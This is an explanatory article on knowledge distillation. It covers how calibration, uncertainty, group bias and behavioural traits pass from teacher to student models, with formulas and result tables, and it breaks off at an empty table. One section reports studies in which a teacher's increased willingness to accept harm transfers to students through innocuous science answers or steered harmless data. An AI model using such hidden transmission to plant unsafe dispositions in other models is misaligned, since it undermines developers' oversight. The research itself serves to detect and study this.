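# What a student model inherits from its teacher beyond the task: bias, calibration, robustness, backdoors, persona and hidden preferences

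## Distillation, and how to tell that a trait has passed

In knowledge distillation, one neural network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and developers distil it to get a model that performs nearly as well with less memory and computing time. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with first compressing a large collection of models into a single small one.

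Developers distil a model to transfer a skill, but the model has other tendencies too. A teacher that answers medical questions well may also overstate its confidence or serve some groups of patients worse than others, and a student that learns to match its outputs could also acquire those tendencies. Here, a trait is any measurable tendency of a model apart from its skill at the task. Whether a trait passes to the student depends partly on what the student trains on, so this section starts with how distillation works.

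### Soft labels and temperature

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which is a single number measuring how far the network's outputs lie from their targets. A network that sorts images into classes finishes by computing one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

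$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. For example, if three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities are roughly 95%, 5% and under 1% at $T=1$, and 52%, 29% and 19% at $T=5$. The ranking is the same, but the unlikely classes now have enough weight to influence training.

That matters because the unlikely classes hold much of the information. A "hard" label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's full set of probabilities, its soft labels, also ranks the wrong ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios between these small probabilities reflect how the teacher groups things, but at $T=1$ the probabilities are too close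 to zero for the student to learn much from them.

The student's loss combines imitation with ordinary training. Write $p_i$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q_i$ for the student's, $y$ for the correct class and $\alpha$ for the weight on imitation:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

The superscripts give the temperature. The imitation term is multiplied by $T^2$ because its gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by weighting the correct labels much less than imitation. They also showed that at high temperature, if the logits average zero for each example, minimizing the imitation term amounts to minimizing the squared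 difference between the student's logits and the teacher's.

The imitation term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, mistakes included. It does not distinguish probabilities that reflect skill from those that reflect a bias. Only correct labels counteract the teacher's errors, and many applications don't have such labels.

### Distilling language models

A language model is a classifier too. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again. Soft labels therefore exist for every position in a text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, write the loss at each position as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's distribution $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$, and average it over the text:

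$$D_{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \sum_c p_T(c)\,\log\frac{p_T(c)}{p_S(c)}$$

This differs from the imitation term above (at $T=1$) only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so the same student minimizes both. Developers use distillation for models they release. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the models of "Flash" size and below in that family were trained by distillation. To save storage, Google approximated the teacher's next-token distribution with a limited number of entries.

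Someone who can only read a model's answers has no such probabilities. They can instead have the teacher write a large number of answers and train the student to make each token in them more likely. Each position then supplies one chosen token instead of a whole distribution, but over many answers the student gets much the same information. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. If the teacher prefers one word to another by 52 to 48, nobody could tell from a single answer, but the preference shows up in the word counts across the ten thousand answers the student trains on.

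Both methods share a weakness. The student practises on texts that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. One early slip can put it in a position its training never covered, and the errors then compound. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores every token of it. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and the on-policy kind to having a coach grade each of your own moves. A common penalty for a token is

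$$\log p_S(\text{token}) - \log p_T(\text{token})$$

which is large where the student was confident and the teacher would have thought the token unlikely. Averaged over the student's own writing, this is the "reverse" KL divergence, with student and teacher swapped in the formula above. The swap has an effect of its own: the forward version pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, and the reverse version lets it concentrate on what the teacher finds most likely. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, built its V4 models this way, merging more than ten specialist teachers into one student with a reverse KL computed over the whole vocabulary.

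### What the student starts from

The student in a language-model experiment almost always starts from a base model rather than from random weights. A base model is an existing model that experimenters adapt by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset. Teacher and student are often copies of the same base model. The experimenter gives one copy a trait, by fine-tuning or by instruction, to make the teacher, and uses a second copy as the student.

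Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper substitute, freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The addition $BA$ has rank at most $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million numbers, setting $r$ to 8 leaves about 65,000 to train. $B$ starts at zero, so a LoRA student is initially identical to its base model.

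A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute, change with each input. Researchers can read activations and alter them as the model runs. Adding a steering vector, which is a fixed direction, to the activations shifts the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Three routes for a trait

A trait passes most plainly when it shows in the teacher's answers on the inputs the student trains on, because the student copies it along with the rest of those answers. For example, a teacher that is overconfident about photographs of animals will produce overconfident soft labels for them, which anyone can detect by checking the labels against the truth.

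A trait can also pass by generalization, when the training inputs never call for the trait but the teacher's answers to them still constrain how the student behaves elsewhere. In a harmless example from 2015, Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because it had learned that 3s almost never occur. After they raised its bias towards that class by a fixed amount, it misclassified 14, so it got 98.6% of the threes right without having seen one in training. Its only information about 3s came from the teacher's soft labels for other digits, which included small probabilities of "3" for 2s and 8s that resembled one.

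The last route depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs on almost any data can then make it more like the teacher in other ways too. This is the usual explanation for how preferences pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

The cases below run in roughly this order, from traits visible in the training data to traits passed on through data that seems unrelated to them, though the boundaries are not sharp. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made a teacher more willing to accept harm to people, had it answer science questions, and kept only the correct answers. Students from other model families trained on these answers also became more willing to accept harm. Shared weights are unlikely to have carried the trait, because the base models differed, and the answers contained no harmful requests or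 refusals. The remaining explanation is that the students generalized from regularities in the answers that a human reader would have trouble spotting.

### The control student

To test whether a student got a trait from its teacher, researchers can compare it with a control student that has the same starting model, inputs and amount of training, but a teacher that lacks the trait. Transmission is the difference between the two students. This is better than comparing the student with the same model before distillation, which can be badly misleading because any training changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the teacher's trait.

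Suppose a base model names owls as its favourite animal 10% of the time, a control student does so 14% of the time, and the student of a teacher with a preference for owls does so 40% of the time. The second student has moved 30 points from the base model, 26 because of the teacher's trait and 4 because of the training itself.

Tang and Yen show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios to make two altered versions, one more inclined to accept harm and the other more inclined to avoid it. Both versions and the unaltered model then answered the same questions, and they trained a separate student on each set of answers. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager can pursue its goal at a stated risk to people or give something up to avoid that risk. The figures are the percentage of scenarios in which the student avoided the harm.

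| Student model | Before distillation | Control (unaltered teacher) | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |

Granite's student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm almost 17 points less often than the control student, but slightly more often than Granite had before distillation. Comparing it only with the undistilled model would therefore hide the teacher's effect. That comparison is even more misleading for Ministral, where the student avoided harm about five points more often than the undistilled model, a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. For the harm-avoiding teacher, the same comparison overstates the effect. Granite's score rose by 27 points, but the control student's rose by about 20.

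Tang and Yen do not establish why the control students moved so far. The unaltered Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, more than any of the three student models did at the outset, so some of the movement may be inheritance from an ordinary teacher. It was not a fixed effect of training on science questions, because Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 35.3% to 26.6% when the unaltered teacher was Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Comparison with a control student therefore isolates only the trait on which the altered and unaltered teachers differ. The four points "owed to the training itself" in the owl example could include habits that both teachers had. The test also does not always detect transmission. With altered versions of the Mistral teacher, the three Granite students finished within a point of each other.

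The control teacher should also be fine-tuned, because fine-tuning a teacher to give it a trait can change it in unrelated ways, and comparing it with an untouched model can't separate those changes from the trait. In an early version of their design, Tang and Yen trained another teacher on examples in the same format but with no content related to the trait. When the models answered without reasoning first, this teacher reproduced 68% of the apparent shift towards accepting harm. They then changed the design, and in the final version a teacher trained on neutral choices, such as whether to number a list from zero or one, scored about the same as the unaltered model. They didn't train students on this teacher's answers, which would have been a stricter control. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers do partly serve as controls for each other, though, because both were trained on the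 same 22 scenarios.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe give somewhat different models. Tang and Yen repeated part of the experiment with three random seeds. The gap between students of the two altered teachers ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite, so the effect in those two models is reliable. But the score of a student trained the same way sometimes shifted by 4 to 9 points between seeds. Ministral's gap of about six points between the harm-accepting student and its control comes from a single run, so I would not rely on it.

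The same test works for on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own answers and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answer 6,943 questions while one of the three Qwen3-32B teachers scored the answers. Students trained on the harm-accepting teacher's scores showed 28.4% and 33.4% harm avoidance, compared with 35.5% and 39.5% for the controls. These gaps are smaller than the ones from teacher-written text.

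A difference in percentage points has the drawback of depending on how strongly the teacher had the trait. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, report a transfer ratio instead. They steered two teachers to varying degrees, distilled students on harmless data only, and tested them on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. The ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2. Transfer grew continuously with the steering in Qwen2.5 but showed a sharp threshold in Llama-2.

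## Calibration and uncertainty: many networks distilled into one

A teacher's soft labels directly show its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence should be correct. If it assigned 99% to those same answers, it would be overconfident. Overconfidence is common, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer classification errors.

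The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

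Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to half its answers, of which 85% are right, and 65% confidence to the other half, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is half of 10 points plus half of 5, or 7.5 points.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero but cannot tell wet days from dry ones. Many papers therefore also report the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is high only when the probabilities are both calibrated and specific.

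### What the average leaves out

Training several networks from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions reliably gives better probabilities. But an ensemble of 100 networks needs 100 times the computation of one. An obvious solution is to distill the ensemble into a single student, as Caruana's group did.

Unlike a single ordinary network, an ensemble also has members that can disagree. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) uses this disagreement to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the input. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, and no member of the ensemble will predict either with confidence. Knowledge uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the members may each confidently predict something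 different.

The calculation uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even spread. If the $M$ members predict $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and their average is $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

The difference $I$ is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network.

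If two ensemble members classifying an input as cat or dog predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.37 nats. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is zero.

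A student trained on the average receives the soft label (0.5, 0.5) in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Showing it each member's prediction in turn does not help, because the imitation loss is linear in the teacher's probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big(-\sum_c p^{(m)}_c \ln q_c\Big) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln q_c$$

The student inherits the ensemble's level of uncertainty but not the reason for it. The reason matters in practice because, as Malinin and colleagues point out, collecting more training data makes sense where knowledge uncertainty is high, but not where the uncertainty is in the data.

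### Distilling the ensemble

In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) distilled an ensemble made up of successive versions of one network. They added random noise to each of the teacher's training updates, so that its weights kept moving among many settings that fit the data about equally well. After each update, the teacher assigned probabilities to a fresh batch of inputs, and the student took one ordinary training step towards them. Over a million steps, the student learned the average of the versions' predictions without the researchers having to store earlier versions.

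On handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 1.536% of test images, the sampled teacher 1.271% and the student 1.307%. Their log-likelihoods were −0.0613, −0.0419 and −0.0502, respectively. The student kept about 86% of the teacher's advantage in accuracy but only 57% of its advantage in log-likelihood. Limited capacity may explain part of this loss, since an average of many networks is a more complicated function than any one of them. In a small two-dimensional problem, a student the same size as the teacher had a KL divergence of 0.031 from the reference answer, and one with an extra layer had a divergence of 0.009. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019) confirms that a student with the teacher's architecture can fall short when uncertainty is higher.

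This student still learns only an average. Malinin and colleagues trained a student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors and so describes a cloud of possible predictions. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, with sum $\alpha_0$. The cloud is centred at $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ and gets tighter as $\alpha_0$ increases. With two classes, parameters of (50, 50) put nearly all the weight close to an even split, while (0.5, 0.5) puts most of it near the two certain answers. Both have the average (0.5, 0.5), but the mutual information is about 0.005 nats for the first and 0.31 for the second, so the student's output can now distinguish the two cat-and-dog cases.

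The training loss is the negative log of the density that the student's Dirichlet assigns to each member's prediction. At first, the Dirichlet barely overlaps with these predictions, because they put nearly all the probability on one class, while the untrained student's Dirichlet is centered near equal probabilities for all classes. Malinin and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it to 1 during training.

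They tested the method on ensembles of 100 image classifiers. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Detection is the chance that a photograph from an unrelated collection of scenes gets a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-100 photograph, so guessing would give 50%. The score is mutual information for models that provide it and total entropy for the rest.

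| CIFAR-100 | Error (%) | ECE (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4 | 9.3 | 75.6 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Student of the average | 28.0 | 8.2 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet student | 27.9 | 4.9 | 83.8 |
| Dirichlet student, extra images | 28.0 | 5.6 | 86.5 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction got 59% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but only 14% of its gain in calibration, and it was slightly worse than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images. The Dirichlet student was no more accurate, but it got about half of the ensemble's gain in calibration and most of its gain in detection. Results on the other datasets vary. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the Dirichlet student had a lower ECE than the ensemble (1.0% versus 1.3%) but a higher error rate than the student trained on the average (7.3% versus 6.7%).

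The extra images in the last row came from another dataset and help show the student how the ensemble behaves outside its training data. The members of an ensemble agree on most of the images they trained on, so a student that sees only those images gets little evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, the Dirichlet student had "holes" far from the training data, where its knowledge uncertainty was low and the ensemble's was high. Adding inputs from that region filled the holes. A Dirichlet distribution also has a limited range of shapes. The members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, which the student covers with a distribution that is too wide. Malinin and colleagues think this doesn't harm detection, which depends only on ranking, but does stop the student from fully matching the ensemble's calibration.

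*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) gives the student one shared body and a separate output head for each member of the ensemble, which avoids assuming a shape for the distribution of the members' predictions. The student is first trained with a single head on the average prediction. That head is then copied once for every other member, and each copy is trained to imitate its own member. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 50 networks reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Hydra, 89.3% for a student trained on the average and 87.3% for a Dirichlet student. Hydra also had the best log-likelihood of the three students.

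Hydra preserved much less of the ensemble's diversity than expected from its design. The ensemble's average mutual information on the test images was 0.1055, and Hydra's was 0.0074, about 7% of that. Even the Dirichlet student had more, at 0.0280. Hydra's heads may stay so similar because they start as copies and share most of the network. For unfamiliar inputs, Tran and colleagues measured how far each student's mutual information was from the ensemble's, and neither method was consistently closer. Hydra is also large for a distilled model, with 29% of the ensemble's parameters compared with 2% for the other students.

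The Dirichlet student ran into trouble with many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to begin converging on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They traced this to the loss, in which very unlikely classes produce larger gradients than likely ones, so training goes into modelling hundreds of negligible probabilities. Their solution is to summarize the ensemble first. For each input with $K$ classes, they compute the average prediction and a single number for how tightly the members cluster around it:

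$$\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_k \bar p_k\big(\ln \bar p_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_k^{(m)}\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator measures disagreement, so $\beta_0$ grows as the members agree more. These two quantities define a "proxy" Dirichlet, and the student minimizes the reverse KL divergence to it. Unlike the original loss, this one gives larger gradients to likely classes.

| ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE, corrupted images (%) | Detection, hardest set (%) |
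|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.9 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 50.7 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 62.7 |
| Student of the average | 77.0 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 48.4 |
| Proxy-target student | 77.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 53.2 |

Both students were better calibrated than the ensemble on ordinary images, and the proxy-target student matched the ensemble on corrupted ones. The proxy-target student also stayed within about three points of the ensemble on three easier sets of unfamiliar images, but it was barely better than chance on the hardest set.

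The benefit of keeping knowledge uncertainty separate was clearest in translation. Ryabinin and colleagues gave German sentences to systems built to translate from English into German. Using total entropy to detect these sentences, the ensemble scored 39.5%, worse than chance, because it was usually more certain about German input than English. Using mutual information, the ensemble scored 82.4% and the proxy-target student scored 70.9%. The student trained on the ensemble's average could use only total entropy, and scored 35.4%.

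Later work has extended these methods. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) adapts the approach to models that predict quantities instead of classes. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) simplifies Hydra's training and adds a loss term that encourages its heads to differ. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) uses a deep latent factor model as the student. Much of the recent work is on language models, where the "ensemble" is often one model sampled many times.

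### Whether a single teacher's calibration passes

With one teacher, overconfidence should pass directly to the student, which learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Good calibration is harder to pass on because it depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and the student is usually less accurate. If a teacher is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, a student that copies its confidence perfectly but is right only 80% of the time is overconfident by ten percentage points. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the standard distillation objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

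Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, came close to a controlled test of this. They divided a teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation, which lowers its confidence without changing any of its answers, and compared the resulting student with one distilled from the unaltered teacher. The figures are for CIFAR-100 and show the overconfident part of the ECE, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

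| Teacher and student | Teacher, unaltered | Teacher, softened | Student of unaltered | Student of softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 |

In both pairs, the student's overconfidence fell by about as much as the teacher's, a little over eight points. That is strong transmission, though two pairs are a small sample. The ShuffleNet student was also seven to eight points more overconfident than its teacher in both conditions. Softening the teacher removed the inherited overconfidence but left this excess unchanged.

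The temperature of 1.5 here has a different effect from the usual distillation temperature. In ordinary distillation, the developer applies the same temperature to teacher and student during training and removes it afterwards, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly has the teacher's original confidence. Kim and colleagues applied theirs only to the teacher. With logits of 5, 2 and 0, a teacher gives its first choice 95%, which falls to 85% when the logits are divided by 1.5. A perfect student of the softened teacher would also give that choice 85% after training.

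Softening the teacher has an effect similar to label smoothing, which discourages excessive confidence by training a model on, say, 90% for the correct class and spreading the remaining 10% over the others. Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident teacher's probabilities as a mixture of the plain correct label, with weight $k$, and well-calibrated probabilities, with weight $1-k$. In their experiments, the loss gave the correct labels a weight of 0.1 and imitation of the teacher a weight of 0.9, so the effective weight on the correct labels is $0.1 + 0.9k$. If $k$ is one half, that weight is 0.55, and the student learns mostly from labels that assign 100% to one class. This would also explain why a slightly underconfident teacher worked well in their tests, since its underconfidence offset the certainty of the correct labels.

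The teacher's calibration also affects how accurate the student becomes. Across 17 teachers, calibration error accounted for 90% to 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the student, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 56% to 68%. This is a correlation among different networks, but the effect is supported by the softening experiment, in which student accuracy rose by 1.0 and 0.5 points in the two pairs while the teacher's answers stayed fixed.

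### What language models inherit

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to tokens or by writing a number such as "85%" after its answer. The written number is ordinary text, so a student can learn to produce it by imitation, whether or not it matches the student's own accuracy.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how some forms of on-policy distillation can make a student overconfident. In these methods, one model serves as both teacher and student. The student is given only the question, while the teacher also gets help, such as a worked solution. The teacher then scores every token of the student's answer, including the stated confidence. If the model would solve a problem in four out of ten attempts, its confidence should be 40%, but a teacher given the solution favours a number near 100%. Zhang and colleagues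 prove that no rule based on the question alone can reproduce the helped teacher's chance of success. The best estimate, by squared error, is the student's own success rate.

Their measurements only partly support this. After distillation on science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose much more, from 31% to 49%. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 59 to 48 points, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. The gap shrank in all eight combinations of model, task and method that they report. In one case, however, confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On a tool-use task, the chance that a correct answer from Qwen3-8B got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly every answer got the maximum confidence.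 The same measure rose in Olmo-3-7B.

They also trained both models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no teacher. This produced a slightly higher ECE than one of the two distillation methods in three of four comparisons. Much of the overconfidence may therefore come from training for correctness in general, not only from the helped teacher.

Their proposed correction is better evidence that stated confidence follows the training target. They had the student attempt each question several times, computed its success rate, and replaced the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's material with that rate, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. In Qwen3-8B on tool use, average confidence fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, within a percentage point of the model's accuracy, and accuracy did not fall. The ECE fell less, from 0.321 to 0.228, because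 individual answers can still be overconfident or underconfident when the average is correct. In Olmo-3-7B, the correction removed only part of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

On-policy training may also be slow to correct an overconfident student. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard on-policy distillation suppresses updates to a token when the student gives it a high probability, even if the teacher disagrees. The paper proposes directly matching the two models' probabilities for the token, which restores much of the missing signal.

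It is less clear how calibration passes to students of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions. The distilled model was better calibrated, and almost perfectly so when it stated confidence above 60%, though it rarely stated less than 55%. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason slowly, so the student seems to have benefited from inheriting R1's habit of reasoning at length, and probably did not copy its confidence directly. However, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning once their accuracy stops improving.

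*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with its 8-billion-parameter student on how well the certainty of each model's wording matches its internal confidence. On one benchmark the two got nearly the same score for different reasons: R1 was more cautious and the student more decisive. The scores alone would wrongly suggest that the student had inherited the trait. None of these comparisons includes a student of a differently calibrated teacher, so they cannot show which effects came from R1 and which would have come from any training on long reasoning.

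### Many samples in one pass

Developers can also distil calibration on purpose. If a model answers the same question 20 times and gives the same answer 14 times, 70% is a natural estimate of its confidence. Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Dist2ill*, found that such frequencies are well calibrated across several model families, given enough samples. Because generating 20 answers takes 20 times as much compute as generating one, they trained the model to write several candidate answers in a single response and added a small network to predict how often each would come up in repeated sampling. They report substantially lower ECE than with existing methods. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence directly. With one response per question, the model's high-confidence answers were about as accurate as those from a method that needs 20 samples, or more accurate,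 though overall accuracy fell slightly.

The older work on ensembles carries over to language models almost unchanged. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) used teachers that combine many passes through Mistral 7B, varying either the prompt or the weights. They trained one student on the average prediction and another with a Dirichlet output, and again only the Dirichlet student can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Both students performed comparably to their teachers on text classification. The Dirichlet student ran between 11 and 36 times faster than the teacher that varied the prompt.

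The teacher can also be a measurement of the model's own internal state. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a probe, a linear formula that estimates from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. On factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on its own answers, with the probe's estimate replacing the stated confidence, cut its ECE on unfamiliar domains from 0.542 to 0.113. The model evidently had usable information about its own reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect. However, the probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer, and it helps little in choosing among several answers to the same question.

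Calibration learned in this way does not always carry over to new data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, before a model starts on a problem, how confident it will be afterwards. The predictor improved calibration on new datasets that required the same kind of reasoning as its training data, but brought no consistent improvement on a different kind of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had partial success with a similar shift, training on tool use and testing on chemistry. Their correction lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.599 to 0.358, which still leaves the model badly calibrated.

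## Group bias: averages that hide who loses

Accuracy and calibration error are averages over a test set, so both can improve while a model gets worse for some of the people it serves. Suppose 90% of the test set comes from one group and 10% from another. The teacher is right for 95% of the large group and 70% of the small one, while its student is right for 97% and 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 93.3%, but accuracy for the small group falls by ten points. Among 10,000 people, the student is right for 180 more people in the large group and 100 fewer in the small one.

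### Measuring the gap

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy separately for each group. Researchers also report the average with each group weighted equally, which in this example falls from 82.5% to 78.5%. Others report only the accuracy of the worst group. The groups may be people sorted by sex, race or age, or the classes a classifier must distinguish.

For yes-or-no predictions there are two other common measures. Write $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $A$ for the group. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap in how often the groups get a positive prediction:

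$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)$$

The equalized odds difference (EOD) takes the truth into account. It compares the groups' true positive rates, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$, and their false positive rates, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$, and reports the larger of the two gaps:

$$\text{EOD} = \max\big(\max_a \text{TPR}_a - \min_a \text{TPR}_a,\ \ \max_a \text{FPR}_a - \min_a \text{FPR}_a\big)$$

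EOD and DPD can give different results. If 60% of the young people in a set of photographs are smiling and 50% of the older people are, a perfect smile detector has an EOD of zero and a DPD of ten percentage points, and it could lower its DPD only by making mistakes.

A student inherits bias when the teacher passes it on, and amplifies that bias by adding to it. If the teacher's accuracy differs by five points between two groups and the student's by eight, the student has amplified the gap by three points. The other five may not have come from the teacher, because a student trained on the same data without a teacher might also have a five-point gap. Distinguishing inherited from amplified bias therefore requires comparing the student with both its teacher and a non-distilled student of the same size.

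### Compression without a teacher

The worry that smaller models treat groups less equally comes largely from work on pruning, which removes weights from a network, and quantization, which stores them with less precision. Neither method trains a student to imitate a teacher. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruned networks can keep nearly the same accuracy but behave very differently on a small set of images. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined who was affected, using networks trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%.

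The networks' rate of wrongly labelling men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that compression amplifies bias, but both changes are small in absolute terms, from 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes, and failures to recognise blond hair increased more for women. The disparity by age is clearer, as errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for young people. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) later reported that, with careful pruning and extra training, networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased.

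### Why soft labels can hurt rare classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) tested distillation itself. In most of the experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a lack of capacity cannot explain those results. The table shows how distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training the same student on correct labels alone.

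| Images | Teacher → student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
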